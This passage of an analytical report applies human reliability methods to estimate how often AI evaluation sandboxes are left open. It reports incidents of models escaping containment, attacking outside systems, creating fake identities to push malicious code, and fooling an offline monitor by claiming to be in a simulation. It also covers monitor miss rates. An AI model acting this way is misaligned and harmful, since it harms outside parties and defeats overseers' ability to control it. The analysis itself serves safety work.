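Some of the incidents were also easy to miss because they started late. In Anthropic's transcripts, the internal research model began to attack neighbouring systems at action 764, and Claude Opus 4.7 first found the real company at action 1,816. But at action 67, Claude Mythos 5 had already committed to publishing a malicious package. A reviewer who read only the first hundred actions of every run would have seen the plan behind the case that worries Anthropic most, but missed the other two incidents.

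Some warning signs did not resemble an attack. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number and sign up for email. Alerting a person whenever a model tries to give up would take little effort and would also reveal exercises that no longer work.

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers block hacking by ordinary users, and auto mode checks actions in the company's coding tool before they take effect. The offline monitor uses a Claude model to read transcripts afterwards, then applies a second filter.

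| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged after the model described the harm |

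The classifiers' success is of limited use because they responded to the opening instructions, which describe a hacking exercise, before the model had done anything. They would also stop the permitted tests, so Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations. Auto mode didn't block the research model's attack because it is instructed to allow intended hacking exercises, and the attack looked like an ordinary one.

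The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. The monitor was therefore not an independent check on the model, much like a reviewer who accepts the author's explanation instead of examining the work.

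Removing the reasoning from every transcript would make the monitor miss different incidents. It caught the research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm the model had done. The monitor did not flag the actions and results themselves, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear. A laboratory could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

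Since the incidents, Anthropic has also built a live monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these cases. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built it in response to the same incidents, so its performance on unfamiliar ones is a better guide to its miss rate.

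Even a correct alarm won't help if the person reviewing it dismisses it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. The same weakness would affect any monitor that needs a person to confirm its findings, though these warnings did not come from the July incidents. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and during a month-long freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Reviewers with that many warnings to judge have a strong incentive to clear them quickly. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

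The estimate should therefore include both how often the monitor flags an open route and how often staff wrongly dismiss the flag. For illustration, if a monitor flags 90% of open routes and staff wrongly dismiss 30% of those flags, the laboratory catches 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of open routes. It misses 37%, compared with 10% if staff acted on every flag.

### Review by a person and an AI together

An AI reviewer can read every configuration change and doesn't get tired. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI reviewer can be valuable if it misses different errors from the human reviewer. The essay responds to a benchmark that tested AI systems on laboratory hazards. The benchmark's creators judged current models unsafe to rely on, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour calculates that if a person finds 80% of hazards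 and an AI finds 70%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the person is exhausted and finds half, together they miss 15%.

These figures assume independence. With the same individual rates, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 20%:

| Relationship between their misses | Share that both miss |
|---|---|
| The AI catches everything the person misses | 0% |
| Independent | 6% |
| High dependence, by THERP's equation | 13% |
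| The AI misses everything the person misses | 20% |

In the last case the AI still finds 70% of hazards, but the person would have found all of them anyway. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much an AI reviewer will add, so a laboratory choosing one should test it on errors that its staff have missed.

Radpour expects an AI adviser's misses to be largely independent of a person's, because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is plausible for slips, such as forgetting to mark a network as internal, but less convincing for mistakes caused by an ambiguous specification, which the person and the AI may both misread. The Mythos 5 case points to another shared weakness, since an explanation that persuades an AI monitor may also persuade a person. If one copy of an AI model writes a configuration and another copy reviews it, their errors could be even more closely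 correlated.

People may also stop looking carefully once an AI has approved a change. Radpour acknowledges this and considers uncritical deference the most dangerous situation. Such deference could weaken the example of the exhausted person, who has the most to gain from the AI's help but may also be the most inclined to accept its judgment. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor problem compared with missed hazards, but the warnings that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed suggest that false alarms can lead to missed hazards.

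Clinical results cited in the essay show a moderate benefit from AI support. In one study, it reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, leaving about 55% of them. In emergency medicine, AI tools reduced misdiagnoses by 37%, leaving 63%. These are net figures that include any new errors the AI caused, and diagnosis differs from checking a network rule. Still, the remaining shares are much closer to THERP's 0.55 probability that a highly dependent checker misses an error than to the 0.1 for an independent checker.

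### How long an error stays open

A check that finds an error late can still limit the damage. The average number of missed routes open at any moment is the number that arise each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. The imaginary laboratory expects 0.3 a year. If each lasted six months, as the fault in Irregular's environments did, an average of 0.15 would be open at any moment. If each lasted a week, the average would be about 0.006.

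A longer duration also makes a model more likely to use the route. Suppose staff carry out 1,000 runs a week in the faulty environment, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the connection.

| Time open | Runs exposed | Chance that at least one run uses the route |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 143 | 0.014 |
| One week | 1,000 | 0.095 |
| Four weeks | 4,000 | 0.33 |
| Six months | 26,000 | 0.93 |

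The laboratory's assumed 0.1 chance of use therefore fits a fault that somebody finds within about a week. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is Irregular's upper limit for incidents across its advanced simulations. Some of those simulations may have been properly closed. If so, the chance per run with an open connection would be higher and the dangerous period shorter.

A regular audit limits how long an error lasts only if it can find the error. If staff inspect every environment every 30 days and miss nothing, an error lasts 15 days on average. If each audit independently misses 10% of errors, the average rises to 18 days, and at 55% it rises to 52. But audits by the same people are unlikely to be independent. An auditor who believes that an exercise is supposed to have internet access will pass it every month, and the error may last until somebody else looks. An automated connection test could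 run every day with little effort and would limit most errors to a day.

Live monitoring, by contrast, usually responds only when something tries to use the open connection. It can stop the first model that tries, but until then the connection stays open to any model or intruder the monitor might miss. After an alarm, staff should therefore repair the environment as well as end the run.

Staff can also find a fault before they discover what happened through it. Irregular closed the connection in July, but Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until August. The repair protected everyone from further runs, but Anthropic could not tell the organisations affected in January what had happened until it found the record.

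## How are unauthorized changes and skipped procedures counted?

Staff sometimes knowingly break the rules by skipping a required review or putting a change into a live system without approval. A skipped review can't catch errors, and either violation can leave a sandbox open, just as an error can. But an analyst has to count violations and errors differently.

### Why a violation has no stable probability

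An HEP does not cover deliberately skipping a review, because the person did what they intended. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, therefore treat violations separately from slips and mistakes, and argue that each needs its own HRA techniques. In their example, a job sends workers back and forth between two places, and they must change radiation clothing each time. The workers learn that they can usually do everything at the far end in one visit with no visible harm, so the shortcut becomes routine, but it fails on the rare occasion when the order of the steps matters.

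Once a shortcut becomes routine for some teams, the average rate describes few teams accurately. If one team in ten always skips the review and the others never do, the average is 10%, but each team's own rate is either 0% or 100%.

The rate also depends on incentives. The NRC's draft THERP handbook describes operators who deliberately loosened equipment tolerances because managers had punished them for shutting down a reactor unnecessarily. A new shutdown policy could have changed that behaviour within days without changing the operators' skill. Suppose a review at a laboratory delays an engineer by four hours, and the penalty for getting caught skipping it is equivalent to losing 40 hours. Someone who weighed only the delay against the penalty would skip the review whenever the chance of getting caught was below 10%. Few people are so calculating, but violations could still rise sharply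 if the review queue lengthens or the audits stop.

Three kinds of violation need separate counts because their causes differ. A routine shortcut saves effort on ordinary work, such as when an engineer reuses last week's list of permitted hosts without the required review. Emergency access, which lets an on-call engineer override the usual approval during an outage, becomes a violation when somebody uses it for convenience or leaves the change in place afterwards. Personal initiative means making an unapproved change in the belief that it will help.

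Hostile insiders are a matter for security analysis. The handbook's definition of error includes deliberate rule-breaking by people who think their own way is better, but it excludes malevolent acts. Saboteurs also try to hide their acts, which makes those acts harder to count.

### How work drifts away from procedure

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen attributed drift to everyday pressures. In a 1997 paper, he described work as bounded by limits of cost, effort and safety. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods. Both move the work towards the safety limit, which is often hard to see until someone crosses it. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, every layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A skipped check adds a hole, which may do no harm for years.

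The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called the process the normalisation of deviance. According to an article in Kelly and Boring's course material, seals in the booster rockets showed damage after three of five flights in 1984 and eight of nine in 1985. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, managers came to classify the damage as "allowable erosion".

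In Vaughan's account, the managers largely followed NASA's own rules, which had been changed to accommodate the damage. If a laboratory similarly relaxes its official procedure over time, its count of violations can stay at zero while the work becomes less safe.

Staff rarely learn from experience on the job to stop taking a shortcut. In the imaginary laboratory's illustrative figures, 0.035 of sandbox set-ups are faulty, 0.2 of the faults open a route, and something uses an open route with probability 0.1. The probability that an unreviewed set-up leads to a used route is therefore 0.035 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0007. An engineer who skipped 100 reviews would have about a 93% chance of seeing no harm, and might reasonably conclude that the reviews were a waste of time.

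The same article cites the engineer Henry Petroski, who observed that safety margins tend to rise after accidents and shrink when there are none. A laboratory that measured its violations in the months after the 2026 incidents would probably get an unusually low figure.

### What HRA methods include

*Improving compliance with safety critical procedures*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives managers practical advice on deliberate breaches, which are a significant cause of many industrial accidents. Specialists had previously classified and quantified inadvertent errors but offered little such advice.

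THERP includes some of these cases under "administrative control". The NRC handbook gives a probability of 0.01 that a person will not carry out a plant policy when nobody checks. The figure is 0.05 for not using written calibration procedures, 0.3 for not using written maintenance procedures, and 0.5 for not using a checklist properly, which means completing each step and ticking it off before starting the next. These values include both forgetting and deliberately skipping a procedure. They are also very uncertain. The range for the 0.3 estimate is 0.05 to 0.9, so the true figure probably depends mostly on the plant.

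The imaginary laboratory's HEP of 0.035 for a sandbox set-up assumes that engineers use the checklist properly. If half of them use it improperly, the HEP for their set-ups is 0.11 and the average is about 0.07. The laboratory keeps the 0.035 figure, but it should watch a few set-ups before relying on it.

HEART has a condition for an incentive to use more dangerous procedures, with a maximum effect of 2. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) applies it to a site where crews are supposed to fill railcars one at a time but often fill several at once to save time. The analyst gives the condition a share of 0.2, which multiplies the chance of moving a railcar too early by 1.2. The multiplier covers only the shortcut's effect on that error, not how often crews take the shortcut, which the analyst learned by studying the job. The Energy Institute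 acknowledges that some HRA methods deal poorly with non-compliance.

### Unauthorised changes at xAI

In 2025 xAI twice blamed problems with its chatbot Grok on unauthorised changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message. These changes breached change control, the procedure for approving changes to a live system, but no model left a contained environment. An unapproved change to a sandbox's network rules could go live in much the same way.

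In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it, The Independent reported. xAI reversed the change once users reported it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

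Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked whether people could change the prompt without review. His question is more useful than the remark about culture because, if xAI required no review, the employee broke an expectation rather than a rule, and an auditor looking for missing approvals would have had no requirement to check against.

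In the second case, a review did exist. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* says that X users again reported the problem and that xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the employee used emergency access, a permission that was too broad, or a colleague's careless approval.

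Afterwards, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It also promised constant monitoring and extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Publication lets outsiders look for unexpected changes, provided the published prompt is the one Grok uses.

A change that a company makes deliberately would not count as a violation, even if it is unpopular. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one such change. In July, xAI itself altered Grok's prompt so that the chatbot would assume that media viewpoints were biased, and users accused it of leaning to the right.

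Calculating a rate from the two known cases in three months would require the total number of prompt changes. The count is probably more complete than a similar count for containment would be, because users could see what Grok wrote, while a sandbox left open usually goes unnoticed.

### Measuring the rate

The most direct method is to compare the changes staff approved with the actual state of the systems. If the imaginary laboratory finds 1,000 changes in its live systems over a year and 20 have no matching approval, its bypass rate is 2%.

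The comparison has to use the running systems, because records can be wrong. The NRC handbook describes a nuclear plant with an excellent system of numbered tags for valves that were out of their normal position. The employee in charge was supposed to return each valve to its normal position after removing its tag. When he was too busy, he removed the tags, left the valves as they were, and asked for another operator to reposition them. Until that happened, the valves were in the wrong position with no tag to show it.

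A daily comparison will usually miss a brief change. If an engineer opens a connection for two hours at a random time, a daily check has a 2 in 24 chance, or about 8%, of catching it. An hourly check would catch it. A log that records every change as it happens would also catch brief changes, as long as the engineer can't switch the log off.

Emergency access needs its own count. The handbook's grades for controlling keys are a good model. Under the best grade, the supervisor limits the number of keys, a board shows who has each one, and every incoming supervisor takes an inventory. Under the worst, anyone can take a key without signing for it. A laboratory where many engineers share one emergency password is close to the worst grade and can't tell how often anyone uses it. For each use, staff should record what changed, who reviewed it afterwards and when they reversed it. A late review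 leaves the change unchecked for some hours but keeps it from becoming permanent by neglect.

Staff can also draw a random sample of changes from the logs and check that a second person approved each one before it took effect, and that the approval covered the version that went live. If 6 of 300 sampled changes fail, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

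Reviewers will sometimes approve a file without opening it. These approvals belong in the review's miss rate, along with errors that reviewers overlook because they trust the author. Counting these approvals as bypasses too would count the same failure twice.

Engineers who know that an audit is coming will probably follow the rules until it ends, so an unannounced sample gives a better estimate. Staff also have a reason to hide their shortcuts if managers punish everyone the count identifies. The handbook recommends asking why people ignored a procedure, and reports that the procedure nearly always turned out to be inconvenient to use.

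### How much a bypass matters

If a share b of changes bypasses review, and review misses a share m of the errors it does examine, the overall share of errors missed is:

b + (1 − b) × m

This formula has the same form as THERP's dependence equations, with b as the weight. The table shows the formula's results when 2% of changes bypass review.

| Errors missed when review takes place | Errors missed overall | Increase |
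|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56% | 1.02 times |
| 10% | 12% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 3% | 3 times |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 times |

If 2% of changes bypass review, the overall miss rate can't fall below 2%, however good the review is. Bypasses add little at a laboratory whose highly dependent reviewer misses 55% of faults. In 1,000 sandbox set-ups with 35 faulty ones, they raise the number of missed faults only from 19.3 to 19.6. With a review that misses 1%, they raise it from 0.35 to about 1. In that second case, halving the bypass rate would cut the overall miss rate from 3% to 2%, while halving the review's own miss rate would cut it only to 2.5%.

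The formula assumes that changes that bypass review contain errors as often as the rest. Changes made at night during an outage probably contain errors more often. If bypassed changes were three times as likely to contain an error, about 6% of all errors would avoid review, and a review that missed 1% of the remaining errors would leave nearly 7% of all errors undetected.

The effect also depends on which checks the shortcut skips. Suppose review and an automated connection test each miss 10% of errors independently, so together they miss 1%. If 2% of changes skip review but still go through the test, about 1.2% of errors get through. If the same changes skip both, about 3% get through. An engineer who edits a live sandbox directly may skip every check that normally runs before launch, so an audit should record which checks each bypass skipped.

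## What does the estimate come to for one laboratory in a year?

The first estimate for the imaginary laboratory used round figures for 1,000 changes of all kinds and came to 0.3 missed open routes a year. The new estimate covers only sandbox set-ups. All five inputs have changed, but they are still illustrative assumptions.

### Environments left open

| Term | First estimate | New value | Reason for the new value | Running result |
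|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per year | 1,000 changes | 500 set-ups | Covers one kind of task | 500 set-ups |
| HEP | 0.003 | 0.035 | THERP value for 12 steps with a tick-off list | 17.5 faulty set-ups |
| Share that open a route | 0.2 | 0.1 | Closed defaults make some omissions harmless | 1.75 open environments, if nobody checks |
| Chance that checks miss the error | 0.5 | 0.55 | One reviewer who depends heavily on the engineer | 0.96 missed open environments |

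The laboratory should expect to leave an average of about one environment open each year, or 0.035 × 0.1 × 0.55 ≈ 0.002 per set-up. If the errors are independent, it will leave none open in 38% of years, one in 37%, and two or more in 25%. A laboratory that left none open last year therefore can't conclude much about how good its set-ups are.

The share of errors that open a route has the least support. Five of the 12 steps control what a sandbox can reach, which suggests a share of about 0.4 and about four open environments a year. The laboratory uses 0.1 because it assumes its platform stays closed when an engineer forgets some of these steps. In the experiment by Nagaraja and colleagues, one mistake in 42 left a barrier open, a share that would give about one open environment every four years.

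Skipped reviews would barely change the total, but later edits would add to it. If staff also wrote 500 separate egress rules a year with an average HEP of 0.029, and the other inputs stayed the same, they would leave about 0.8 more routes open.

### The chance that a model uses one

Suppose models carry out 5,000 evaluation runs in the open environment, and 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, meaning that the model acts against an outside person or system. The chance of at least one harmful run is:

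1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.39

Multiplying 0.96 open environments by 0.39 gives about 0.38 environments a year in which a model does harm, or roughly one every two and a half years. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 32%.

The first estimate was 0.03 used routes a year, about a thirteenth of the revised estimate. Nearly all the increase comes from the HEP, because a set-up with 12 steps has about 12 times the error probability that the laboratory first assumed for a single change. The other revisions to the estimate roughly cancel out.

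A laboratory working at Irregular's pace could complete five thousand runs in a faulty environment well before a monthly audit reached it.

### Harmful runs at Irregular and Anthropic

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is the upper limit Irregular gave for incidents in its advanced simulations. Irregular has not published the number of incidents or simulations, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the limit the true rate is.

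In its first review, Anthropic reported six harmful runs among 141,006, or 1 in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000. But four of the six came from the same evaluation and attacked the same company, so the uncertainty is greater. Counting incidents instead of harmful runs gives three in 141,006, or 1 in 47,000.

The denominator is also unsuitable, because it counts all 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic has not said how many actually had an open connection. If only a tenth did, the rate among open runs was about 1 in 2,350, and the chance of a harmful run in the imaginary laboratory's open environment would rise from 39% to 88%.

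Later findings make the figure harder to correct. The seventh harmful run came from a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed, and whose size Anthropic has not published. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives 1 in 69 million, but this is not a meaningful rate because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking exercises.

The numerator could also be too low. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real system. Its wider search found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", but there may have been milder ones, such as failed attempts.

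### AISI's tests with internet access

In late July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range, which is a simulated network, with an existing range. It tested seven models in 122 runs and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Claude Mythos 5.

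| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall 8% therefore depends on the mix of models. The other five models produced no harmful runs in 44, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because a true rate of 6% would give the same result about 7% of the time.

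In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Because the first harmful run may have made others more likely, ten harmful runs out of 122 are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

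The instructions may have contributed too. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the most serious run by restarting Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. They simulated everything outside the model and edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still submitted the code in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it submitted the code in 3 of 25 samples.

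A rate of nearly 100% from that starting point is consistent with 21% for whole runs, because most runs never reached that point. An analyst who uses a rate from another study therefore needs to know at what stage the researchers began counting.

### Anthropic's simulated replications

Anthropic built three kinds of simulated test to learn how often its models would repeat the behaviour in the 2026 incidents. The first was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The second was an ordinary coding task that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The third was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face.

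| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The same model's rate of harmful runs ranges from 0% to 82%, depending on the scenario. The models' ranking also changes. Mythos 5.1 did about as badly as Opus 5 in the hacking exercise but better in the sandbox test. A laboratory therefore can't use one rate for a model in every evaluation.

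The 82% figure is probably too high for ordinary runs, partly because Anthropic's automated auditor, the AI system that ran the exercise, tried to elicit misbehaviour. The company also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described some or all of its surroundings as fake, which makes its conduct harder to judge.

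Järviniemi and colleagues had the same difficulty and excluded GPT-6 Astra from their restart experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, partly because some models call their surroundings simulated even in ordinary use. Mythos 5 did so on the real internet, so a laboratory would be unwise to dismiss the simulated results altogether.

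### Why the rates are so far apart

A harmful run requires an open connection, a reason for the model to go looking for it, and a decision to act on what it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in ten has an open connection, one open run in 500 goes wrong in a way that leads the model outside, and one model in five then attacks somebody:

0.1 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

This is close to Anthropic's first count, although one in five of the models that got outside went on to attack. AISI's rate has no first factor because every run had internet access, and the difficult range made the second factor larger. Anthropic's replications largely remove the second factor as well, because the exercise had no permitted solution. The figures from all four sources could be roughly right for what each one measures.

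Staff decisions also affect the second factor. Anthropic's internal research model attacked a real company after its target had shut down. Anthropic later restarted the model from a point soon after the shutdown, with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time, so the harmful-run rate from that point fell to zero with the same model and connection.

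None of these rates can serve as an HEP, because they are measured per model run rather than per set-up by staff. AISI's 8% includes no staff error in opening the connection, because staff granted access on purpose. Anthropic's replications had no live connection for staff to leave open. AISI (2026) likewise treats alignment as an additional question, and argues that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

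The disagreement between the sources matters less for the imaginary laboratory than it might seem. The next table holds the number of open environments at 0.96 a year and the runs in each at 5,000, and changes only the harmful-run rate.

| Harmful-run rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of at least one in 5,000 runs | Environments used per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 | Anthropic's first count | 0.19 | 0.18 |
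| 1 in 10,000 | Irregular's upper limit | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 2,350 | Anthropic's count, if a tenth of the runs were open | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 12 | AISI's tests | Almost 1 | 0.96 |

The highest rate is almost 2,000 times the lowest but produces only about five times as many used environments, because even a rare behaviour is likely to occur at least once in thousands of runs. The rate has a greater effect on the amount of harm. At AISI's rate, about 410 of the 5,000 runs would be harmful, compared with an average of 0.5 at Irregular's limit.

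### One staff error behind many runs

An engineer who leaves an environment open makes one error, whether models then carry out ten runs in it or 5,000.

Treating each run as a separate chance for staff error can make an audit look far more reassuring than it is. Suppose an auditor checks the connection in 5,000 runs and finds none open. If the runs came from 500 environments, ten from each, the auditor has checked 500 set-ups, and the true share of open environments is probably below 0.006. Counting the runs as 5,000 independent checks would put that limit at 0.0006. If all 5,000 runs came from one environment, the auditor has checked only one set-up and learned very little about the other 499.

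Environments can also share an error. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent failures by models. An analyst therefore shouldn't count the four cases as four staff errors, or the seven runs as seven.

Shared errors change how often bad years occur and how bad they are, even when the average stays the same. Suppose every fault at the imaginary laboratory comes from a template shared by five environments, each with 5,000 runs.

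| | Separate errors | Errors shared by five environments |
|---|---|---|
| Open environments per year, on average | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Errors that leave environments open | About one a year | About one every five years |
| Runs exposed by each error | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Chance that an error leads to a harmful run | 39% | 92% |
| Chance of any harmful run in a year | 32% | 16% |
| Harmful runs per error, on average | 0.5 | 2.5 |

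With a shared template, the laboratory would have incidents less often, but each error would do more damage. A few years without an incident would then be even weaker evidence that its environments are closed.

### How uncertain the result is

The expected number of harmful runs a year is 0.96 × 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.48. Suppose the HEP, the share of errors that open a route and the harmful-run rate are each uncertain by a factor of five, so that each true value probably lies between a fifth of the estimate and five times the estimate. If the three uncertainties are independent, they combine as follows:

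5^√3 ≈ 16

The square root appears because independent uncertainties partly offset one another. The expected number of harmful runs could therefore range from 0.03 to about 8 a year, or from one every 33 years to one every six or seven weeks. If all three inputs were too low by a factor of five, the result would be too low by a factor of 125, but that is unlikely if the inputs are independent. The inputs may not be independent, because rushed staff could make more errors and also write worse task prompts, which give models more reason to look outside.

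The reviewer's miss rate stays at 0.55 in this calculation, because multiplying it by five would put it above 1, the highest a miss rate can be.

An uncertainty factor of five seems reasonable for the HEP and the share. The THERP values for a set-up differed about sixfold, depending on working conditions, and the alternative shares of 0.4 and 1 in 42 each differ from 0.1 by a factor of about four. For the harmful-run rate, a factor of five is probably too small, given the range in the evidence. If that rate were uncertain by a factor of 50, the combined factor would be about 90.

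The middle estimate is also lower than the average, because multiplying an input by five adds more harmful runs than dividing it by five removes. If the range is symmetrical around 0.48 on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of 16 either way, the average is about 1.3 harmful runs a year. A laboratory setting aside money for incidents should use the average.

The range covers only harm by models, but intruders can also use an open route. METR (2026) reports that attackers probed its public systems in May 2026 and tried to access internal data through an endpoint METR had inadvertently exposed. They failed, but the attempt shows that the fifth term would need a separate rate for intruders.

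### Updating with the laboratory's own counts

A laboratory can narrow the range by testing finished environments after review and counting those that are open. It then combines the count with the original estimate, giving each a weight. Suppose it treats its starting value of 0.002 per set-up as equivalent to having seen half an open environment in 250 set-ups. That is a weak starting belief, which a year's data can easily outweigh. After an audit, the new estimate is:

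open share = (0.5 + open environments found) ÷ (250 + environments tested)

The table gives the results of testing all 500 environments from one year. The ranges come from a standard model for rare events, which uses a gamma distribution for the starting belief and a Poisson distribution for the count.

| Open environments found | New share per set-up | Expected per year | 95% range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
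| No audit | 0.002 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 0 | 0.0007 | 0.3 | 0 to 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 3 | 0.9 to 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 7 | 3.4 to 12 |

Finding none cuts the estimate to a third. Finding one leaves it unchanged but narrows the range. Finding ten would suggest that part of the original chain was badly wrong, such as the assumption that engineers use the checklist properly.

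The laboratory should count shared errors once. If four open environments came from one template, counting four errors would make the estimate look more certain than it is. It is better to record both the one template error and the four environments, since the number of environments determines how many runs the error exposed. If the connection test misses a tenth of open routes, 500 tests provide only about as much evidence as 450 tests that miss none.

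A count of incidents can't update the estimate without the number of runs scanned. METR said in August 2026 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it did not say how many runs it had scanned. With a harmful-run rate of 1 in 10,000, a scan of 1,000 runs would find nothing 90% of the time, even if every run were open to the internet, while a scan of 100,000 open runs would almost certainly find something. A scan that finds nothing also can't show how many of METR's environments were open, for the same reason that Anthropic's transcripts can't.

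The share of finished environments that are open is the most useful input to measure. Measuring it directly replaces three separate guesses: the human error probability (HEP), the share of errors that open a route, and the chance that checks miss those errors. The number of used environments rises in proportion to this share, while the effect of the harmful-run rate levels off once an environment has thousands of runs. The test is easy to repeat, and staff can close every open environment it finds.

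A year's 500 set-ups will still produce only a few cases. If the laboratory has kept its old configuration files, it can also rebuild and test earlier environments, with no model inside. At the estimated rate, 2,000 old set-ups would include about four open environments.

The harmful-run rate is harder to measure, and the result goes out of date sooner. A laboratory can't safely leave thousands of runs open to the real internet to see what happens, a simulation changes how some models behave, and each new model needs a new measurement. The HEP alone is easier to measure, because 500 audited set-ups would contain about 17 faulty ones, enough to estimate it to within a factor of about two. That estimate would help the laboratory decide which steps of the procedure to fix, but the laboratory still wouldn't know how many of the faults open a route.

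## How far can such estimates be trusted?

The imaginary laboratory's estimate starts from a THERP value of 0.035 for a sandbox set-up. Researchers have tested THERP and similar methods by comparing analysts' predictions with error rates measured separately. The results give some support to rough comparisons between tasks, but much less to an annual total.

### Estimates compared with known error rates

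In the 1990s the British specialist Barry Kirwan gave 30 practising analysts descriptions of 30 tasks and asked them to estimate the HEP for each, without knowing the real values he held. Ten of them used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method that Kirwan had helped to develop for the British nuclear fuel industry. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real value, and 38% were within a factor of three. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the real values. No method clearly outperformed the others.

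An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten still leaves a wide range. For the sandbox, the HEP could be anywhere from 0.0035 to 0.35, or between about two and 175 faulty set-ups a year out of 500. More than a quarter of Kirwan's estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

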